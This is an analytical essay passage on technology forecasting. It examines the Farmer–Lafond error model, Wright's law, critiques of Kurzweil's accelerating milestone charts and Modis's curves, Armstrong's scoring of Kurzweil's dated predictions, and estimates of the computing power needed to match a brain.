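Backblaze's records make it possible to work through one forecast and compare it with the outcome. Farmer and Lafond have 20 yearly prices for hard disks, so m is 19. They estimate μ̂ at −0.58 and K at 0.32. Suppose a forecaster used these figures at the start of 2009, when Backblaze was paying $114 per terabyte, to look 14 years ahead. The central forecast is

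$114 × e^(−0.58 × 14) = $0.034 per terabyte.

The bracket in the error formula is 14 + 14²/19 = 24.3, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.32 × √24.3 = 1.58. Allowing for shocks that carry over, with θ at 0.63, raises the standard deviation to 2.13. A 95% interval extends about 2.1 standard deviations each way, which is a factor of e^(2.1 × 2.13), or about 88, above and below the forecast. The forecaster would have expected a price between $0.0004 and $3.

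In November 2022 Backblaze paid $14.40, nearly five times the upper limit. Adjusting for inflation would lower that to about $10, still well above the limit. A 95% interval should miss one time in twenty, and critics talk about disks because progress in them slowed, so one miss doesn't refute the method. But it does show that even an interval spanning a factor of several thousand can be too narrow when the trend changes.

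The memory shortage is a more serious problem for the model. For DRAM, Farmer and Lafond's figures are −0.45 for μ̂ and 0.38 for K. The logarithm of the 16-gigabit chip's price should have fallen by about 0.4 in eleven months. It rose by 1.7, more than five standard deviations from the forecast. Average prices over whole years and all kinds of chip would show a smaller jump, but if shocks follow a normal distribution, even a jump half as large should happen less than once in 300 years. Farmer and Lafond had looked for evidence that extreme shocks are more common than a normal distribution allows, and found little. But a sudden surge in demand seems able to produce such shocks, at least in memory.

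### Wright's law

Time may not be what drives the improvement. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = A × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Wright's law narrowly beat an exponential in time in the hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues, mainly at long horizons. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on 51 technologies and found them nearly tied, with Wright's law again a little ahead. The two rules usually erred in the same direction.

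Devendra Sahal had explained the near tie in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r while cost falls exponentially at rate μ, cost also falls as a power of cumulative production, with exponent w = μ/r. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate μ at 0.121 and r at 0.318, so w is 0.38 and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 23%. Production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the data, so the two laws are hard to distinguish. Lafond and colleagues also based their Wright's law forecasts on the actual production of later years, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

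The two laws give different forecasts when the pace of production changes. If sales of a device stop growing, an exponential in time predicts that its cost will keep falling as before, while Wright's law predicts that it will fall more slowly. If Wright's law is causal, governments and companies can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. Lafond and colleagues stress that the causal link is not established, and a fall in price can itself increase sales. Wright's law also describes long-run production costs, so it does not rule out a shortage like that of 2026, when buyers bid up the price of memory and factories could not quickly make more.

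### The technologies that are missing

Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly, including oil, nuclear electricity, petrol, maize, cane sugar and gas pipelines. They judged each technology on its complete record, but a forecaster with six years of falling prices can't know whether the fall will still look significant after twenty. Some of the 13 may have improved at first and then stalled. Trend forecasts do worst on such technologies, so leaving them out of the accuracy test makes forecasting look easier than it was at the time. The effect may be modest with only 13 technologies excluded, but its size can't be determined from the published results for the other 53.

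Earlier selection matters more, because the database that supplied most of the series contains only what its makers could find in published sources. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten years of unbroken price and production figures. Products that fail commercially rarely leave such a record. The charge-coupled memory that Moore plotted in 1975 could not have qualified, because Intel sold it for only a few months. Lafond and colleagues note that their data come from experience curves in the literature rather than a representative sample, and say a "strong sample bias" is likely. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* describes a second collection with a similar origin, whose compilers looked for long series on as many technologies as they could find.

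Farmer and Lafond checked their sample by repeatedly discarding a random half of the 53 technologies, and the pattern of errors hardly changed. This shows that no small group of technologies produced the result, but not whether the result holds for technologies outside the sample.

The 53 technologies are also a poor sample of information technology. About three quarters are chemicals and metals, many from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, and only four, including disks and DRAM, are computer or electronic hardware. The hindcasts are good evidence that a technology whose cost has fallen steadily for years will probably keep getting cheaper at a similar rate, but they can't show that every information technology does so.

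## Charts of historical milestones that seem to speed up

Kurzweil applies his law of accelerating returns to history as well as to machines. *The Singularity Is Near* begins with charts that run from the origin of life to the computer and, he argues, show important changes coming faster and faster. The charts contain only dates, and someone has to choose which events to include, whereas other people can check a price series by measuring the prices again.

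Each point on the best-known chart is a milestone. Its horizontal position gives the number of years before the present, and its vertical position gives the number of years until the next milestone, both on logarithmic scales. Several thousand years passed between agriculture and the wheel, for instance, but only a few decades between the telephone and the computer. The points lie close to a straight line with a slope of about 1, which means that

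time to the next milestone = c × time before the present

where c is a constant. If one milestone is ten times as recent as another, its successor arrived ten times as quickly. Kurzweil reads the line as acceleration.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, heard Kurzweil present such charts in 2000. In *Postscript Re*, Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit. Lanier wrote that a pessimist could line up Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the recent failures on Mars, and forecast the end of space exploration. Someone in the 1960s could have plotted 1776, the American Civil War, women's suffrage and the civil rights movement, and predicted a moral singularity for about 1969.

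Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied to Lanier that his trends became clearer as he added points. He asked whether Lanier imagined that some calculating device of 1901 had better price-performance than the devices of 2001. This is a good answer for computers, which have prices and speeds, but it doesn't help with milestones, because no one can determine from records whether the Renaissance was one event or twenty.

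### How a list produces the line

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, a 2006 blog post, explains how the line could arise without any acceleration. The older an event is, the less it interests people. Someone living in 1600 would have found as many momentous events in the previous century as we find in the twentieth, but someone compiling a list of milestones today reduces that century to "the Reformation". Someone who wants the list to cover a very long period and still include recent events will tend to spread the entries evenly over a logarithmic timeline.

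Even if exactly one notable event had happened every ten years for a million years, a chart of those events could seem to speed up. A compiler with room for six entries might choose the events from 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years ago, and the gaps between them would shrink toward the present.

| Entry, years ago | Years to the next entry | Gap divided by age | Events left out in between |
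|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 0.9 | 89,999 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.9 | 8,999 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.9 | 899 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 | 89 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.9 | 8 |
| 10 | – | – | – |

Each gap is 0.9 times the age of the entry, so the points lie exactly on a straight line with a slope of 1. The gaps shrink from 900,000 years to 90 years even though the pace of events never changed.

Merging or splitting events can change the trend a list shows. One list that Kurzweil used has a single entry for about 1950, which covers nuclear energy, the transistor, DNA and Sputnik. Its next entry is the internet, 45 years later. If the list had separate entries for the first reactor (1942), the transistor (1947), the structure of DNA (1953) and Sputnik (1957), the gaps up to the internet would be 5, 6, 4 and 38 years, which would show a burst of progress followed by a long lull.

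Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before he published it. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have pointed to 1800. Someone compiling the invented history in 1800 would likewise have chosen events 10, 100 and 1,000 years before that date and drawn the same line.

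Kurzweil replied to Drum by email and to Kelly in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006). He said that a line on a logarithmic time axis cannot be extended into the future, and that the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past. He is right about the axis, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present never reaches the present. But the invented history produces the same line without any acceleration, so the line alone does not show that change has accelerated.

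This doesn't prove that history kept a steady pace. The blog post's author suspected that population growth did speed up invention over the last two thousand years, because more people make more discoveries, but had not worked out how much of the pattern this effect explains. Evidence for such a speed-up would have to come from something other than a list of hand-picked events.

### Whether the lists are independent

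To answer the charge that he had picked his own milestones, Kurzweil plotted 15 lists and described them as independent. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis counted 12 independent lists. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) wrote that all the data came from two of his own articles, and that the fifteenth list was an average of 13 of the others. One of the remaining lists was Modis's own. Another came from the Nobel laureate biochemist Paul Boyer, who had sent his milestones without dates, so Modis supplied them.

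Even 12 seems too high a count of separate lists. The raw lists in Modis (2002), *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, show that he also assigned the exact dates for two of the 12, Carl Sagan's and the American Museum of Natural History's. Boyer's list and Sagan's give the same dates for the first humans (2.6 million years ago) and the widespread use of stone tools (1.7 million). Two other lists come from the same book of symposium papers. The lists that are separate also disagree widely, with dates for the control of fire ranging from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago.

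Of the lists that came with dates, only Sagan's runs from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which each second represents about 475 years. His last eleven entries, from the first dynasties of Sumer and Egypt to the present, are all 400 or 500 years apart, so his list shows no acceleration over the past 4,800 years. Modis blamed the calendar, because Sagan seemed to be reporting what happened in each second. The criticism is fair, and the example shows how strongly a list's format can determine the spacing of its events.

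Even if the lists had been independent, the main problem would have remained. Using many compilers guards against one person's preferences, but not against a bias they all share. If they all know the twentieth century better than the twelfth, their lists will agree and all show acceleration.

### Modis's two curves

Modis had collected the lists to test a forecast of his own. He first used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice might be biased. He then gathered 12 lists from other sources and added one himself, partly because the others included almost nothing from the twentieth century. The 13 lists contained 302 dates.

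He wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone added to the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all the milestones were equally important. The change is then

ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the common importance and ΔT the gap to the next milestone. Halving the gap doubles the change. Since I is the same for every milestone, this "complexity" is only the gap turned upside down, and it contains no information beyond the dates.

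To combine the lists, Modis sorted the 302 dates into time buckets that grew wider towards the past, and took the peak in each bucket as one of 28 standard milestones. He said clusters in the data had suggested these buckets. But buckets of this kind tend to produce dates that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as these 28 are. Each milestone is on average 2.2 times closer to the year 2000 than the one before. The gap between a milestone and the next is typically about half the earlier milestone's age, and always between 0.35 and 0.9 times that age.

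Modis also assumed that one law had operated since the Big Bang. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) instead finds two patterns. In one of them, the universe developed more and more slowly over its first few billion years.

Modis then fitted two curves to the change per milestone, using the milestone's number x in place of time. In the exponential, each milestone brings 2.13 times as much change as the one before. The other is the slope of a logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

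change = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀))) (1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

Here M is the total change that will ever occur, α sets how sharply the curve rises, and x₀ marks its peak. The curve grows almost exponentially at first, peaks at x₀, and then falls symmetrically. Modis estimated x₀ at 27.89, which corresponds to about 1990.

Dividing I by the predicted change gives the time to the next milestone. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) lists the resulting dates.

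| Milestone after the internet (1995) | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |

The 2002 paper gives 2038, 2083 and 2152 as the first three dates on the logistic curve, because its count starts in 2000 instead of 1995. On the exponential curve, milestones would arrive every six days by 2022, and infinite change would follow within a year.

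Modis preferred the logistic, but the data give little reason to choose it over the exponential. He compared the fits by chi-square, which scales each point's distance from the curve by its estimated error and adds up the squares. The logistic scored 20.2 and the exponential 28.3, and both are acceptable fits for 27 points. The difference of 8.1 would still clearly favour the logistic if the estimated errors were right. However, the two curves separate only over the last few milestones, and the dates of about 1950 and 1995 appear only in Modis's own list. He gave such dates an arbitrary average error because there was no spread between lists to measure. The exponential implies a gap of about 29 years after the 1950 milestone, where his list has 45, so much of the evidence for a slowdown comes from two dates that he chose. Modis himself called the better fit and the position of the last point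 "weak arguments".

Modis's case against Kurzweil rests more on the principle that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever, which he takes to mean that every exponential trend is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil had written that many technologies were nearing the "knee" of their curves, where growth becomes explosive. Modis replied that an exponential has no knee, because it grows by the same percentage in every period and the apparent bend moves with the scale of the chart. If the knee means the point where growth starts to affect society seriously, he put it at 7% to 13% of the eventual ceiling, using US oil production, world population and Moore's law as examples, which would leave room for at most a 14-fold increase.

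The principle may be true, but Modis's ceilings have not been reliable. In the same chapter, he wrote that US internet use had already reached its ceiling of 72% of the population, and that use outside the US and the European Union would level off at 33%. More than 90% of Americans and roughly three quarters of the world's people now use the internet.

Modis also conceded the main objection to milestone charts, including his own. He wrote that people's fading memory of older events would be enough on its own to explain the exponential pattern. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and Modis wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either.

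### Modis's dates in 2026

The exponential trend has failed to predict new milestones. In a twenty-year update, also titled *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that none had appeared in 2008, 2015 or 2018. A defender could nominate the smartphone for 2008 and perhaps deep learning for 2015, but nobody could compile a list of milestones six days apart.

The logistic has forecast better than the exponential, though Modis himself judged the result. Modis (2022) expected the next two milestones in about 2033 and 2078. A year later, Modis (2023), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, counted AI as the latest milestone and moved the next one to about 2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates AI to 2023 and expects a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing around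 2050. By that date for AI, it came 28 years after the internet, whereas the logistic had forecast a gap of 38 years and the exponential about 13. The last three gaps on his lists are still shrinking, at about 50, 45 and 28 years, so his own data do not yet show the slowdown that he dated to the 1990s.

Modis changed his list of milestones along with his forecast. He now uses 14 milestones from human history, dates the domestication of fire to 700,000 years ago instead of 325,000, and combines agriculture with the first cities, which had been separate milestones some 8,000 years apart. In 2023 he placed AI just past the peak of complexity and expected it to add less complexity than the internet, but in 2026 he placed it at the peak and expected it to add more.

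The peak has also moved with the end of the list, from milestone 27.89 of 28 in 2002 to 13.71 of 14 in 2026. When Modis fitted the same curve to 13 evolutionary transitions chosen by another writer, Richard Coren, the peak fell at 12.83. Kelly's complaint that the singularity is always near seems to apply to Modis's peak too. One likely reason is that compilers leave out recent events until their importance is clear, which lengthens the last gap and bends the curve downwards just before the present.

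### Changing history to test a trend

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who also scored Kurzweil's predictions, proposed a different kind of test, which he calls counterfactual resiliency. It applies to *non-causal models*, his name for forecasts that extend a past pattern without explaining what causes it. Armstrong imagines changes to history that fit what we know about fields such as biology and economics, and asks whether the forecast would still match the outcome. A plausible change counts against the model if it would alter the past trend, and so the forecast, but not the outcome, or if it would alter the outcome but not the trend.

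Kurzweil's account of history did badly when Armstrong tested it against imagined changes to the past. The climate could have been different, asteroids could have taken other paths, or the huge volcanic eruption at Toba about 74,000 years ago could have killed every human. Important technical insights could also have come earlier, so that AI arrived much sooner. Each of these changes would alter the dates on the chart or the date of AI, and nothing in the model links the two.

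Compilers' freedom to choose milestones weakens the chart further. If the dinosaurs had survived or the Greeks had industrialised, compilers would have chosen other events for their logarithmic timelines and drawn much the same line. The line could therefore look the same whether computers arrived in 1850 or 2300, so it is useless for predicting their arrival.

Moore's law did much better. Armstrong imagined that Intel had gone bankrupt early, that silicon was scarce, or that nobody had invented photolithography, which uses light to print circuits onto chips. None of these changes clearly broke the trend, and he concluded that it was resilient.

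Commenters on LessWrong, where Armstrong posted the test, raised several objections. One asked who decides whether an imagined history is plausible, since otherwise the argument comes down to "I said so". Armstrong answered that a defender must now either give up the model or explain why the imagined history is wrong, and that both sides are then discussing causes. This is a reasonable use for the test, though it means the test can prompt a discussion of causes but doesn't settle it. Armstrong himself called the test informal and subjective.

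Another commenter questioned how easily history could have gone differently. People on different continents developed agriculture independently at least seven times within a few thousand years, after a very long period without it. If a common cause, such as the end of the last ice age, made farming likely at that time, the date farming began was less accidental than Armstrong assumed.

A third critic complained that Armstrong had used asteroids as an argument against Kurzweil's data but not against Moore's law. Armstrong replied that Kurzweil's data already include mass extinctions, so adding another is fair. The comparable shocks for Moore's law are economic, he said, and real recessions had not stopped it. He accepted that a worldwide communist takeover might have stopped it, and that the law perhaps needed the words "in a market economy".

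A deeper weakness of the comparison is that a trend can pass the test simply because nobody understands it. Armstrong came close to saying this when he wrote that some small change might have derailed Moore's law, but "we just don't know what". We can easily invent a history that delays agriculture because we know something about what farming requires, but we know less about what kept chips improving at a regular rate.

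One commenter suggested that progress was regular because the semiconductor industry used Moore's law as its road map and worked to keep up with it. Others replied that a target can't be the whole explanation, because medicine would not have cured ageing by 2000 if doctors had set that goal in 1950. But if the road map did help to keep progress regular, Armstrong left out an obvious alternative history, in which chipmakers never agreed on a schedule.

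## Scoring Kurzweil's dated predictions

Armstrong's imagined histories test a forecast without waiting for its date, but the dates of some of Kurzweil's forecasts have already passed. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and readers can now compare the first two descriptions with what happened. Unlike a hindcast, this test uses predictions made before anyone knew the outcome. But a grader still has to divide the text into separate predictions, decide what words such as "common" mean, and establish the facts. Kurzweil puts his accuracy for 2009 at 86%, while two groups of volunteers who graded the same predictions put it at 42% and 30%.

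### Kurzweil's own score

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009. He graded 115 of them correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. He included those 12 in his success rate of 86%. He thought including them was fair because the book gave its dates by decade, and because his critics had said he was wrong by decades or centuries rather than a few years.

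Earlier in 2010, Kurzweil had counted only 108 predictions in the same book and scored himself at 94%. There is no fixed rule for what counts as one prediction. In the longer count, one sentence about encryption counted as two. He graded the first (nearly all communication is digital and encrypted) partially correct and the second (governments can get the keys) correct.

The three predictions Kurzweil graded as wrong were that cars would steer themselves on intelligent roads, that a company in the north-western United States would be worth a trillion dollars, and that people would create most text by speaking. He meant the second, about Microsoft, partly as a joke, but the company did pass a trillion dollars in value in 2019. The third prediction appears twice in his list. He graded it as wrong under education but as partially correct under computers, where it came with a claim about the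 accuracy of speech recognition.

Several of his other grades are hard to accept on his own evidence.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's grade | Evidence he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Computers are common in clothing and jewellery | Correct | iPods worn on clothes, hearing aids, jackets with pockets for gadgets |
| Three-dimensional chips are common | Correct | Stacked image sensors, and a forecast that a newer type would have 6% of the chip market by 2015 |
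| Phone calls routinely include high-resolution video | Correct | Skype, and an Apple service launched in June 2010, though most US carriers did not yet offer mobile video calls |
| Ten years of continuous economic expansion, "despite occasional corrections" | Correct | US output per person up about 10% since 1999, though lower in 2009 than in 2005 |
| The average household has more than 100 computers | Essentially correct | An estimate of about 30 per home, plus 30 or more in each car |

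Kurzweil could defend some of these grades. He predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common, not that most chips would be three-dimensional, and many image sensors were stacked. The household count is harder to defend, since 30 computers in a home and 30 more in a car make only 60.

### Rennie's criticism and Kurzweil's reply

The science journalist John Rennie argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that most of the predictions had so many loopholes that almost nothing could prove them false. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil told a conference that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to fit in clothes and surroundings. Taken literally, this was false. If it only meant that phones and tablets would take over much of what computers did, it had largely happened before he spoke, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale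 since 2002.

Rennie's method works for any vague forecast. Anyone who proposes a generous reading should check whether it was already true when the forecast was made, because if it was, the forecaster predicted nothing on that reading.

Rennie also questioned the originality of one prediction. Admirers credit Kurzweil with foreseeing in 1990 that the public would use computer networks for information and shopping. But by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals on the Minitel network for tasks such as looking up phone numbers. This makes the prediction less impressive, though Rennie accepted that it did not make it wrong.

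He also accused Kurzweil of switching between strict and loose readings of his predictions. Kurzweil relied on his exact words to defend his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses, noting that he had never said they would be widespread. Elsewhere, though, he complained that critics read him too literally.

Kurzweil objected publicly to the article. According to an editor's note that IEEE Spectrum added on 30 December 2010, he began with the article's use of the word "foolproof" and emphasized it heavily. An editor had inserted the word after Rennie checked the text, and the magazine expressed regret. The word was unfair, but Rennie's point about loose readings does not depend on it.

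Kurzweil gave a fuller defence in his self-assessment, where he accused his critics of selection bias. One of them had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, ignoring nearly all of the 127 that Kurzweil counted as successes. He was right that a few hand-picked failures can't give a success rate. A complete list removes that bias, but Kurzweil was grading his own predictions, which is another source of bias.

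### The volunteers' grades

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) first graded ten predictions picked at random, and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. One reader, who accepted a prediction only if every part was right, put the score at 10% to 20%. Armstrong then looked for more graders.

His second post, *Assessing Kurzweil*, explains how he broke the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on LessWrong and a futurology forum to grade them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Eighteen people signed up, and the nine who finished gave 531 grades in total. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, so those who stopped early could not have favoured the easy ones.

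Armstrong gave the predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true. He told the graders to read vague words as someone in 1999 would have, not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt, and not to mark a statement down for being trivial.

A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, chose which statements to grade and covered 171 of them. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019. Of 46 volunteers, 34 sent in a total of 3,078 grades, and 24 of those volunteers graded the whole list.

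| Grader | Forecast year | Predictions | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

("Right" includes essentially correct and weakly true, and "wrong" includes weakly false. Rounding makes the last row add up to 101%.)

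For 2009, 59% of the grades from Armstrong's own volunteers were a plain "true" or "false". Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the 2019 grades as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% impossible to decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The failed predictions included widely available, fully convincing simulated touch, and phone calls with three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room. The volunteers graded the 2019 predictions within months of the end of that year, so any that came true late had less time to count than in the first round, though extra time would not have made the predictions about touch come true.

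The graders' agreement is harder to judge than their totals. Giving each of the nine volunteers equal weight, instead of each grade, barely changed the result for 2009. Yet Armstrong's volunteers and the Youtopia graders differed by 12 percentage points on almost the same statements. Part of the reason may be that Armstrong told only his own volunteers to judge each statement separately from its neighbours, so a Youtopia grader could more easily mark a true statement false because it stood next to a false one. For 2019, Armstrong's *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores* also lists each prediction's average grade and the spread around it, so readers can see which predictions divided the graders.

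Most of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' must come from disagreement about what his predictions meant or about what had happened by 2009. Different ways of counting can't explain it. Armstrong's list has 25 more statements than Kurzweil's, but if all 25 were false and Kurzweil's other grades stood, he would still have scored 127 out of 172, or 74%.

One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil counted each core of a processor as a separate computer, and that he seemed to call things common once they were on sale. Another pointed out that the volunteers might not know about recent technology, and suggested showing them Kurzweil's evidence to see whether they changed their grades. This would be a good test, because new evidence can correct a factual mistake but is less likely to change what someone means by "common".

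Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record. That poor self-assessment is a reason to discount Kurzweil's confidence in his later dates, because a forecaster who counts 3 misses where others count 80 or more has few acknowledged errors to learn from.

### Hardware trends and human habits

Kurzweil regards his exponential charts as perhaps his most important predictions. If he is right about them, predictions that only extend a chart should have done better than predictions about how people would use the technology. Neither he nor Armstrong scored the two kinds separately, but so few of the hardware predictions contain a number that those can be checked one at a time.

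Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. He graded this correct by counting a graphics card that cost about $500 and had a theoretical peak of 0.9 trillion. That is fair for work that suits a graphics card, such as drawing images or simulating fluids, but an ordinary program running on the main processor was far slower.

Kurzweil also predicted that supercomputers would reach 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's speed. The fastest machine in November 2009 ran at 1.76 million billion, about an eleventh of that. He graded the prediction essentially correct because IBM was building a computer of the required speed for 2012. He predicted the same speed for networks of idle home computers and graded this prediction correct too, although the largest network he cited ran at 3.9 million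 billion, about a fifth of the target.

For 2019, Kurzweil expected the same 20 million billion calculations per second from a device costing $4,000 in 1999 money, or about $6,000 in 2019 money. Together with his prediction for 2009, this implies that calculations per dollar would rise 5,000-fold in ten years, doubling every ten months. In 2019, a desktop computer at that price was roughly a thousand times too slow. Filled with graphics cards, it would still have been several hundred times too slow at ordinary precision. His projection of clock speeds failed in the same decade.

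Kurzweil's predictions about how people would use technology have a mixed record. In 2009 people read on screens, bought music as files and studied at a distance, as he predicted, but they did not dictate most of their text, and pupils did not work mainly by voice and stylus. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* looked through the predictions for 2019 and thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Carbon nanotubes had not replaced silicon, for example, but neural networks, speech recognition and machine translation were widely used.

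The hardware predictions did not clearly do better than the others, partly because Kurzweil assumed faster growth than the record supported, and partly because a prediction with a number in it leaves less room for a generous reading. However, the size of their error can be measured, which is not possible for a prediction like computers in earrings. The supercomputer forecast was off by a factor of eleven, or three to four years, which a true-or-false grade does not show.

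### What a naive forecaster would have scored

A score of 42% is hard to judge unless we know what someone else would have scored. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was much better than chance, but when a reader asked how he had calculated chance, he called it a subjective impression and said there was no decent way to set a base rate. A better baseline would be the predictions of an informed person in 1999 who expected existing trends to continue and little else to change. Random statements about the future would be too easy to beat, since almost all of them would be false.

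Someone who expected little to change would have got many of the predictions right. One grader commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* that they had to mark the prediction about intelligent roads as false. They then had to mark the next prediction, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, as true. Kurzweil also gave himself full marks for predicting that the United States would still lead the world economy and that household robots would not yet be fully accepted.

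Hindsight makes it hard to say which predictions were easy. When one commenter called China's rise obvious, another replied that its economy could have stalled as Japan's had.

A naive forecast for supercomputers can be made by extending the trend in the TOP500 ranking. Its fastest computer improved from 60 billion calculations per second in June 1993 to 1.34 trillion in November 1998, just before Kurzweil's book came out, which is a doubling every 14.5 months. Extended to November 2009, the trend gives 0.74 million billion calculations per second, which is too low by a factor of 2.4. Kurzweil's figure was too high by a factor of 11. In this one case, the simplest form of his own method did better than he did.

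A naive strategy is to reject every statement on the list. By the grades of Armstrong's volunteers, someone who did this in 1999 would have been right 46% of the time for 2009 and 67% for 2019, against 42% and 24% for Kurzweil. A plain percentage is the wrong measure, because the sceptic can score higher without being a better forecaster, since it is easier to deny a specific claim than to think of one that turns out true.

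A better score would give more credit for surprising successes. If people at the time gave an event probability p, a forecaster who correctly predicted it could earn log₂(1/p) points. Correctly predicting something that everyone thought 95% likely would earn 0.07 points, and correctly predicting something they thought 10% likely would earn 3.3, about 45 times as much. The score would also need penalties for misses. Both the credit and the penalties require probabilities written down in 1999, and Kurzweil gave none. A baseline would need records like the one a commenter remembered making at school, when they read the book and marked in the margins which predictions seemed right.

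The predictions also depend on each other. Cheaper and smaller chips helped make several of them true, including light laptops, music players without moving parts and cameras in phones. A commenter pointed out that a forecaster could make a thousand predictions about computer speed in a thousand consecutive minutes, and nearly all would succeed or fail together. If Kurzweil's 147 predictions were independent, the standard error of his 86% would be about 3 percentage points, but if they succeeded or failed together in groups of ten, it would be about 9.

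### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, has not yet reached its deadline. In the test, judges hold typed conversations with a computer and with people and try to tell which is which. In 2002 Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet on the prediction against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and it must do as well as the people when the judges rank all four by how human they seem.

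In December 2026 the forecast has three years left and looks much stronger than it did in 2010, when Rennie reported that researchers called the timetable highly unrealistic. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges who talked for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the AI for the human 73% of the time. This would not have won the bet, which requires two-hour conversations. Even passing the test would not show that a computer can do everything a person can. Some forecasters now expect AI to match the best human experts before 2029, while others expect it to take a decade or more.

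Kurzweil may turn out to be right about the date but wrong about the method. According to IEEE Spectrum, he forecast that researchers would work out how the human brain operates and then build an AI on that basis. The systems of 2026 came mainly from training large neural networks on text and other data, and nobody has reverse-engineered the brain. If a computer passes on time, graders will have to decide whether to count the date and the method as one prediction or two.

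Kurzweil says that his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct" if an AI passed the Turing test a few years late. In a film he made about his ideas, an AI character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win their bet in that case.

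## Dates for a computer powerful enough to run a brain

Forecasting when computers will match the brain takes two estimates, a trend in price-performance and a threshold, the speed a brain needs. If the trend is exponential, it reaches the threshold at this date:

date = t₀ + D × log₁₀[C / (B × p₀)]

C is the computing speed needed to run a brain, B is the budget, and p₀ is the speed one dollar buys in the starting year t₀. D is the number of years price-performance takes to rise tenfold, which is about 3.3 doubling times. A tenfold error in C, B or p₀ moves the date by D years. An error in D changes the whole wait by the same proportion, so it shifts the date most when the threshold is far away.

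Forecasters can look up past prices, but nobody has measured C. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collects published estimates that run from about 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. If price-performance doubles every two years, that range alone spreads the possible dates over more than a century.

### Moravec and the retina

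Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his threshold on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand what it does, and robot-vision programs do something similar. About a million nerve fibres carry its output, each reporting edges and motion in one patch of the image, and Moravec estimated that it processes ten images a second. His calculation has three steps:

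- A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
- Repeating them ten times a second takes 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs 100 million MIPS.

The last step of Moravec's estimate scales from the retina to the brain by volume. He also gives neuron counts of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would lower the threshold to one million MIPS, which the largest supercomputers of 1998 had already passed.

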